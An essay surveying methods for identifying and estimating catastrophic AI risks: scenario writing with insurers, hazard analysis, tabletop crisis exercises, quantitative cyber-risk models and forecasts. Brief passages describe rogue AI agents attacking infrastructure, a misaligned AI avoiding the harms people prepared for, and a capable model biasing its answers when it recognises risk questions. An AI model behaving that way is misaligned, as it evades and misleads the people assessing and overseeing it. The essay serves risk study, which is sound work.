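Testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. In 1930 nobody could have estimated the chance of a nuclear reactor melting down, because nobody had described a reactor. Forecasters who can't describe an event don't know what evidence would make it more or less likely. Careful forecasters reserve some probability for "anything else", but they have no evidence for how large it should be and no test to run.

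Drug regulators rarely have to look for dangers that have never occurred. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues give the example of liver damage. Doctors know what it looks like and how serious it is, so a regulator mainly needs to find out how often a new drug causes it. But medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count such harm. Where nobody has done that work, people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

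### Writing disasters and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. "Dark speculation" is their name for moving events out of the unimagined group before they happen. It works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes one detailed scenario.
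2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who set the terms of insurance, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates.
5. It publishes the scenario and the figures for decision-makers to use.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the cycle repeats.

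Each scenario lists who acts, what they do and in what order. To help prevent a disaster, it also needs a turning point where a different action would have averted it. In one example, a terrorist uses a chemistry model to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces in New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride. One turning point is the request to the model. If the developer detected it, security agencies could start watching laboratories. A scenario can therefore help identify a safeguard even if nobody trusts its numbers.

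The numbers come from a standard insurance model:

X(t) = sum over i from 1 to N(t) of Z_i

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and Z_i is the loss from each one. If disasters arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues add this up for every kind of disaster that anyone has observed or imagined:

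estimate = [sum over observed kinds of λ × ξ] + [sum over imagined kinds of λ × ξ]

They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history but would have noticed a share π of the imagined risk anyway:

baseline = [sum over observed kinds of λ × ξ] + π × [sum over imagined kinds of λ × ξ]

The next table gives an invented example.

| Kind of disaster | Rate | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
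|---|---|---|---|
| Software outage (observed) | 2 every 5 years | $50 million | $20 million |
| Attack that closes several ports (imagined) | 1 in 200 years | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Engineered epidemic (imagined) | 1 in 2,000 years | $100 billion | $50 million |

The full estimate is $120 million a year. An analyst who used only history would estimate $20 million, and one who also noticed 30% of the imagined risk would estimate $50 million.

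This comparison doesn't show that the new estimate is more accurate, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the baseline's shortfall against their own estimate rather than the truth, which guarantees that the baseline does worse. Whether the new estimate is closer to the truth depends on how well the underwriters judge the losses from imagined disasters. The model allows for errors in these judgments but assumes that they average zero, so they make the estimate noisier without making it too high or too low on average.

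For rare disasters that is a strong assumption. Suppose the figures in the table are correct, but the underwriters overestimated both imagined rates tenfold. Their estimate is then $1,020 million, which is $900 million too high, while the estimate of the analyst who ignored the imagined disasters is only $100 million too low. In general, adding imagined losses is more accurate than leaving them out only if the estimate of those losses is less than twice the true figure. Errors of this kind also don't cancel out, because an underwriter who is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low will, on average, give about five times the true figure.

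Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious underwriters could cause a regulator to ban a technology without good reason. They propose having one group imagine possible disasters and a separate group question them. This works if underwriters become more careful as the imagined disaster gets larger, which the researchers assume but do not explain. Their model also treats disasters as independent, although attackers who discover a new weakness may exploit it repeatedly.

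### The terrorism precedent

The US Treasury already carries out part of this procedure for terrorism by describing a hypothetical attack to insurers and asking them what it would cost. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers had no useful record from which to price terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires certain insurers to offer cover for it, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and all but the smallest have had to take part since 2017.

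The scenarios are specific. In one, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer works out what it would pay and what the government would pay. For an attack on nuclear power plants, the total came to more than $240 billion.

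In August 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit) proposed a similar exercise for AI. According to the paper, the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year and draws on far more firms than private exercises do. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in the 2023 exercise at Lloyd's of London. The paper also notes that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. But a government guarantee supports that market, so its growth is weak evidence that the insurers' estimates are accurate.

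The precedent also covers only half of the method, because the insurers estimate how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to implausible disasters. Insurers cannot do this if they estimate only cost, so an AI version would also need to estimate frequency.

Insurers have less to offer on that question. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies missing data on the frequency and severity of AI losses as an obstacle to pricing. On severity, the proposal reasonably answers that much of the damage would resemble losses insurers already price. A hospital without power suffers much the same losses whether a person or an AI agent cut the supply, but experience with power cuts does not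 show how often an AI agent would cause one.

Insurers also have a reason to be accurate only when their own money is at stake. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. For the largest disasters, the underwriters in an AI exercise would therefore be estimating losses they would mostly not have to pay.

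### Working forwards from abilities and backwards from harms

Hazard analysts work through a fixed set of prompts to try to rely less on inspiration. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the space and nuclear industries. The assessor lists a model's capabilities, the subjects it knows about and its "affordances" (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as run code or send email). The assessor then asks what harm a combination of these could cause, and also works backwards from harms to society to find what could lead to them.

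Suppose an AI agent can read sales data, knows how hospitals buy medicines, and can place orders. Working forwards from these abilities, an assessor might find that the agent could order the wrong drug. Working backwards from "patients go without insulin", the assessor might find that hundreds of hospitals' agents could react to the same rumour of a shortage and empty the warehouses. Each agent would be acting sensibly, so testing one agent would probably not reveal the danger.

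With 20 capabilities, 20 subjects and 10 affordances, there are 4,000 ways to choose one of each. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors sample these combinations instead of trying to cover them all. The assessors record likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works mainly backwards from losses to their causes. As *E-LENS* (2025) describes it, analysts first list the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, then the hazardous states that could lead to those losses. They map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for commands that would put it into a hazardous state. For example, an AI agent managing a hospital's network could create a hazard by disconnecting a device that is keeping a patient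 alive, or by failing to disconnect one that is spreading malware. Analysts can use STPA to find ways accidents could happen even when every component works as intended.

The results of STPA depend on the list of losses that analysts draw up first. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, as they do about an aircraft that could crash. People agree less about a chatbot that changes its users' political opinions. If the analysts don't count that as a loss, they won't look for the ways it could happen.

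Analysts can also describe a known danger in more detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six catastrophic risks from hazard to event to consequence. Laying out these steps shows where someone could intervene and lets modellers and expert panels assign probabilities to them. But Chin chose risks that people already discuss, including three because leading developers typically test for them, so the paper does little to identify new dangers.

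### Rehearsing a crisis with officials

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, officials act out a crisis. The first exercises dealt with problems such as nuclear proliferation, and RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six sessions held in 1995 on attacks on information systems. The current series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers define as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

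*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing the US president's senior security advisers, and need no preparation. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. Notetakers record which judgements the players' decisions depended on and what they wished the government had prepared.

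In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Across four runs, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for military preparations, but if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. It would be hard to do both. They also listed measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 players were analysts and 17 were current or former government officials or staff, so the findings partly reflect the views of people who study such crises professionally.

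*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest set, ten exercises about biology with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, a pandemic follows, and governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI transforms the biological threat or only adds to it, and about whether to restrict models or pursue the people who would misuse them. They also had to judge when to escalate, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is appealing under deep uncertainty because it would also help in a natural outbreak.

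*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem. The officials could not independently assess the first model and had to rely on its developer's account. They also had not agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis, and spent time debating that instead of responding.

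Players rarely discover a new danger in these exercises, because the designers write the crisis in advance. They do learn what information they would need but lack, which gives assessors questions to work on and governments material for crisis plans. Repeating a scenario with ten groups also helps to show whether a conclusion depends on who took part, but not whether players would reach the same conclusion in a different crisis.

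### Where imagination goes wrong

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

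Dark speculation is vulnerable to this error because underwriters need details to estimate a loss. A radioactive bomb at one corner in Atlanta on one particular Tuesday has practically no chance of happening, but what matters is the rate of such bombs in cities generally. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping writers and underwriters apart, which stops the writers from judging their own stories, but the underwriters still read the details. It would be safer for one group of underwriters to estimate the loss from the detailed story and another to estimate the frequency of the wider class from a plain description. The classes must not overlap, or the agency will count some disasters twice.

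Hazard analysts are somewhat better protected against overestimating a scenario's likelihood because they break it into steps. If an attack requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the whole attack has about a 3% chance. Officials in an exercise are the least protected because they must accept at the start that the crisis has happened. They may leave thinking it is more likely, even though they have seen no new evidence.

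People also tend to imagine dangers they already fear. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative ran with the Munich Security Conference a year before RAND published its own exercises about viruses. In the scenario, extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. This danger may well deserve the worry, but rehearsing it again does not uncover a new one. Carpenter and colleagues suggest having varied teams write scenarios and auditing how they choose them. RAND also seeks players with varied backgrounds, but they mostly respond in different ways to a danger that someone else chose. Wisakanto and colleagues' prompts are a better remedy because they can lead an assessor to combinations that nobody already feared, though the people who wrote the prompts may have left something out.

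No method can show that a list of dangers is complete, and a long list can make this easier to forget. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When they removed whole branches, people barely increased the probability they gave to "all other problems", and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Carpenter and colleagues concede that people who speculate systematically may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adding an ample buffer to the assessed risk for dangers nobody has foreseen, but that does not settle how large the buffer should be.

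A method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could help estimate how many dangers have been missed. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 40 dangers and another, working separately, lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's dangers, so it probably found about half of all the dangers such teams could find, which suggests a total of 60. Together they have listed 50, so about ten are missing. If both teams share the same fears, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low, so it is best to treat it as a minimum and to choose teams with little in common.

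Publishing the list could also give attackers scenarios to copy, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system might avoid the harmful actions people had prepared for and choose others. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although their procedure has the agency publish each one. Outsiders could not check the private scenarios for errors or point out what the writers had missed.

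## Estimating probabilities from models and expert judgement

After listing possible disasters, assessors need to estimate how likely each one is. When a disaster has no record of past cases, they can either break it into steps and estimate the probability of each step, or ask forecasters for the probability of the whole event.

Engineers developed the step-by-step method, called risk modelling, for industries such as nuclear power. By 1975 there had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their frequency by counting them, so the Reactor Safety Study, a US government project, divided a meltdown into smaller failures of equipment and operators. It estimated how often each failure happened and combined the results.

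AI developers mostly measure only what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. They also want analysts to write scenarios and estimate probabilities as part of the same process. Otherwise, analysts tend to estimate whatever is easiest to measure, and their scenarios can't be used to compare risks.

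### Building a risk model

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method they developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and tested on cyberattacks.

The modellers first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Existing lists of each gave them 560 combinations. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that had happened before and that AI might make worse. In one scenario they kept, a mid-level criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom.

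They then break the scenario into parts:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success has parts of its own, such as getting into the network, moving through it and encrypting the files. The modellers take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 aims. If an attacker needs every step, the modellers multiply the probabilities. If any one of several independent methods would do, they use a different formula:

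P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But each time modellers add a step, they risk leaving out another route an attacker could take.

The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI from crime statistics, case studies and an expert's review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities in one scenario before sending it out. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the check covered only one reviewer.

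Next, the modellers link each part of the scenario to a test of hacking ability. They use Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. They order the tasks by difficulty and choose about five levels. For each level, they ask experts, for example, how likely the criminals would be to get into the network if a model could reliably solve tasks up to that level but no harder. Analysts can then estimate a new model's risk from its test scores, without assembling another panel.

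In the fifth step, each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately revise their figures.

Finally, a computer draws a value for each part at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Each time, it uses the same expert's ranges for every part, because experts who give high figures for one part may do so for others. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% chance. They expect 1 and 50 successes, which average 25.5. Averaging the attacks and the chances separately, then multiplying, would give 16.5.

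An invented example shows why it helps to estimate the parts separately:

| Part | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 10% | 18% | 1.8 times |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $389 million | 3.9 times |

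The loss nearly quadruples even though no single part doubles. A developer that tested only whether AI made attacks more likely to succeed would have expected the loss to grow by a factor of 1.8.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With ten parts and five levels of AI ability, a single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, all with ranges and reasons. Because of this workload, the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human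 expert checked the answers for implausible figures.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI in the question became more capable. Some experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from everyone else's, but others did not. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of their best guess from the others' varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline.

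For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were, the simulated experts' results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

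With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but the drop also came partly from the arithmetic. For quantities, the researchers used a standard formula for the average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

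The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average loss even when the most likely loss stays the same. Suppose an attack most likely costs $5 million but could cost anything from $2 million to $40 million, with an average of $10.3 million. If the simulated experts keep the same most likely figure but narrow the range to between $2 million and $8 million, the average falls to $5 million. The estimated loss roughly halves, although nobody has given a reason to expect cheaper attacks.

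Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI and left out most of what defenders might do in response, so the estimates could be too high. They also think their method underestimates rare, extremely costly attacks, which could make the estimates too low. The numbers are more useful for finding weak points in an attack, but a human panel should still check any result that depends on the simulated experts.

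Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision. In their framework, assessors place each risk in one of ten levels, using broad bands for severity and likelihood, and a report card combines the results. They estimate likelihood in three parts:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Broad bands better reflect how little the assessors know, but multiplying three uncertain numbers can produce a result far more uncertain than any one of them.

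### How ranges combine

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average yearly loss from criminals who misuse its model. It expects 1 to 10 serious attempts a year, a 1% to 10% chance that each succeeds, and damage of $10 million to $100 million per success. The estimated loss ranges from $100,000 a year with every input at its lowest to $100 million with every input at its highest. Each input is uncertain by a factor of 10, so the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

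Those extremes are unlikely if errors in the three inputs are independent, because an input that is too high will often offset one that is too low. Suppose each range is a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the truth is above it and a 5% chance that it is below. The chance that all three inputs are above their ranges is then only one in 8,000. If the logarithm of each input also follows a bell curve, which makes the input "lognormal", the widths combine through their squares. Each range covers one power of ten, so:

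top of range / bottom of range = 10^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^1.73 ≈ 54

The developer can now give a 90% range of $430,000 to $23 million, which is far narrower, but only because it assumed that the errors are independent. If the model is better at hacking than the tests showed, more criminals will probably try to use it, more of them will succeed, and each success may do more damage. The next table shows how the range changes as the errors become more closely related. The middle estimate is about $3.2 million in every row.

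| How errors in the inputs are related | 90% range | Top divided by bottom | Average of the estimate | Chance that the true figure is above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.43 million to $23 million | 54 | $6.6 million | 0.2% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | $0.19 million to $53 million | 281 | $14 million | 2% |
| Move exactly together | $0.1 million to $100 million | 1,000 | $29 million | 5% |

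A developer that wrongly assumes independence could therefore underestimate the average loss by a factor of four and the chance of a very large loss by a factor of more than 20.

The same mistake can occur within a single attack, because one skill may get an attacker past several defences, just as one disguise can get a request past both a model and its filter. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. However, they leave out some connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack as its chance of success rises.

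Even a bell curve may be too precise, because an expert who puts a probability between 1% and 10% may have no view about where in that range it lies. Analysts call such a range an **imprecise probability**. In betting terms, the expert would pay up to 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, would sell such a ticket only for 10 cents or more, and would not trade at prices in between.

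If the developer's three inputs are imprecise in this sense, the evidence supports only the full range of $100,000 to $100 million. The developer would then need a decision rule for sets of probabilities, such as maxmin expected utility. Murray and colleagues considered using imprecise probabilities but noted that the calculations can be demanding. Analysts can still calculate the extremes by hand, which is worth doing before they choose any bell curves.

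### Bayesian networks

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows from causes to effects. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks more broadly than to follow one attack step by step. Their networks would map the conditions, including improvements in defence, that together determine whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. They reviewed AI companies' published thresholds and concluded that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios.

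Their case study is phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages. In an invented version, the chance that a phishing campaign succeeds depends on two things:

| | Company has an old email filter | Company has a new email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI | 20% | 8% |
| Criminals do not use AI | 10% | 4% |

If criminals use AI in 60% of campaigns and half of all companies have the new filter, 11.2% of campaigns succeed. If every company had the filter, 6.4% would succeed. A regulator with a 10% threshold could see that AI had raised the risk above that level and that wider use of the filter would bring it back below.

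Analysts can also work backwards from evidence. If they learn that a campaign succeeded, the probability that the criminals used AI rises from 60% to 75%. They can therefore update a network with new incidents and test results as they arrive, without rebuilding it.

The main drawback of Bayesian networks is the number of probabilities they require. A fact with two yes-or-no causes needs four, but one with ten causes needs 1,024, and no panel of experts will estimate that many carefully. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so analysts have to simplify how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Step-by-step scenarios are probably better for finding the weakest point in a known attack, and networks for judging the combined effect of a threat and its defences.

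### What the modellers have not settled

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and lists unsolved problems. Its authors include developers of SaferAI's method, the network proposal and Wisakanto's framework, so they are describing problems in their own work.

Researchers have found no agreement on which kind of risk model suits which risk. There is also no good way to handle dependence between a model's inputs. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45, which is a reason to keep models small. Most modellers assume the inputs are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Some participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor, since it can make estimates look more reliable than they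 are.

Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to declare an AI model safe. Modellers can only work through a few scenarios, so the total risk they estimate may be a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. It may still be adequate for deciding which defence to build first.

Validation is harder still because the AI catastrophes being modelled have not happened, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. Workshop participants discussed partial substitutes. Modellers can check whether the result depends heavily on an uncertain input, or whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. They can also test one step in the model, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. Only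 the last check uses real-world evidence, so it seems the best use of a limited budget.

Participants disagreed about using AI models to simulate experts. Simulated experts are cheap and do not tire, and few people understand both AI and the relevant danger. But using AI models to estimate the risk from AI models is circular, and a more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers.

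The workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most participants thought that important new evidence should prompt updates in addition to scheduled ones. Two cases from 2025 support this view. According to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month early in the year. By November, investigators had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. A risk model based on the assumption that attackers were skilled humans would have needed two updates before its first annual review.

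There was more agreement that the field needs several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar results, analysts can be more confident, and if the results differ, analysts learn which assumptions matter. Two models might even give different estimates of the total loss but show that the same defence would reduce it most. Using several models is sensible if they really are different, but three models that use the same benchmark and the same nine experts will share the same errors. Nobody can weight models of AI catastrophe by past accuracy the way weather forecasters can, because forecasters see results every day.

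### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of the whole event directly, without estimating each step. Their answers vary enormously, partly because they are answering different questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI estimated a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance that it would by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

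In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from four leading AI models and reports the median. AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The panel's question was slightly different.

| Source | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
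| AIRO | Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel | Catastrophe from any cause | not given | 4.2% | 10% |
| AIRO | Catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The gap between the panel and AIRO widens over time. The panel's figures imply a risk of a little under 0.1% a year, both up to 2030 and in the two decades after. AIRO's figures imply about 0.1% a year up to 2030 and nearly 0.3% a year after that. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI will become more dangerous in the 2030s and 2040s.

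Some heads of AI companies have given much higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as estimating a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei's own words in September 2025 were vaguer. He gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, but didn't give a date.

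If Amodei meant extinction, he disagrees with the panel by even more than the gap between 25% and 2% suggests, because extinction should be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. If his 25% also covers outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, the two figures are hard to compare. Musk's figure could refer to any time in the future. Nobody has asked all of these experts about the same event, so the percentages alone do not show that they disagree by a factor of ten.

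The four models behind AIRO's forecasts gave estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the 6% median alone leaves out much of their disagreement. The forecasts are also not independent, because all four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic and probably learned from many of the same texts. Those texts probably included human forecasts of AI risk, so any agreement with human experts may be partly imitation.

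AIRO also forecasts the risk under different conditions, which is more useful for planning. The institute had each model forecast the best score on a broad index of AI ability six months later. Assuming a score near the top of each model's own range raised the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of about 1.4. This does not show that slowing AI progress would reduce the risk by the same factor, because faster progress might coincide with other changes, such as weaker regulation.

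### How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance at about 2%, and AI experts put it at about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

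Forecasts of more general abilities have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers apparently expect more than 60 years to pass between machines doing every task better and machines doing every job, which seems too long to explain by slow adoption alone. The wording of the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

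If forecasters made full use of the evidence, they would move their predicted dates later about as often as earlier. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, despite occasional revisions to later ones. This pattern suggests that the older forecasts were biased. It is weaker evidence of bias in current forecasts, because forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, and too few forecasts of this kind have come due to check whether they have.

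Forecasters who underestimate AI's progress do not necessarily underestimate its harm, because safeguards might also be better than expected. Still, a forecaster whose low estimate of harm for 2030 depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

AI forecasters have a short but improving record. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting. This is good evidence of how well AI models forecast questions that resolve within months, but much weaker evidence of how well they can forecast a catastrophe in 2050, since even human forecasters with excellent records may be badly wrong about rare events.

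### The case for numbers and the charge of false precision

People can agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent learned that colleagues who had all agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Experts could easily differ as much over what counts as "meaningful uplift", a phrase AI companies use in their safety frameworks. When experts write down numbers for each part of a scenario, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage.

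Numbers also make it possible to compare risks and correct mistakes. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in losses. If losses then hardly change, the modellers have to find out why, whereas an analyst who predicted a "significant" rise could always claim to have been right.

Critics answer that a number looks more scientific than the guess behind it, and that people remember the number and forget the caveats. Safety engineers saw this happen with the Reactor Safety Study. In 1978 a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in early 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, when a minor fault grew worse through operators' mistakes. The study had correctly identified small leaks and human error as major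 contributors to the risk, so its analysis of how accidents could happen was more useful than its overall risk estimates.

For now, an AI risk model can probably show which step an attacker depends on, or which uncertain input matters most, even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten. It can't yet support a claim that the total risk is below some limit. Reporting the uncertainty more fully is a better response to false precision than refusing to give numbers, since every release already implies a judgement about the risk.

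Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, instead of treating them as point estimates to plan around. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening also does little to help someone choose between actions, unless forecasters say how that chance would change under each action.

### Reporting a range to a decision-maker

A decision-maker needs to know what event a probability range describes, by what date and with which safeguards in place. The report should specify whether the range is a 90% interval or the full set of values the evidence allows, and which dangers it leaves out. It should also show how the range would change if errors in the inputs were correlated, and how the range compares with the limit that matters for the decision.

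For the developer's invented estimate of yearly losses, with a limit of $50 million, a good summary might read as follows:

> With the current filters, average losses from criminal misuse next year are probably between $0.4 million and $23 million (90% range), with about a 1% chance that the true average exceeds the $50 million limit. This assumes that errors in the three inputs are unrelated. If the errors are correlated, the range widens to between $0.1 million and $100 million, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 9%. These estimates exclude accidents and attacks by states. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the input that further testing could narrow most.

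This shows the decision-maker that how the inputs are related matters more than adding a decimal place to any of them. Rounding also helps, because a figure of $23.2 million would suggest more precise knowledge than anyone has.

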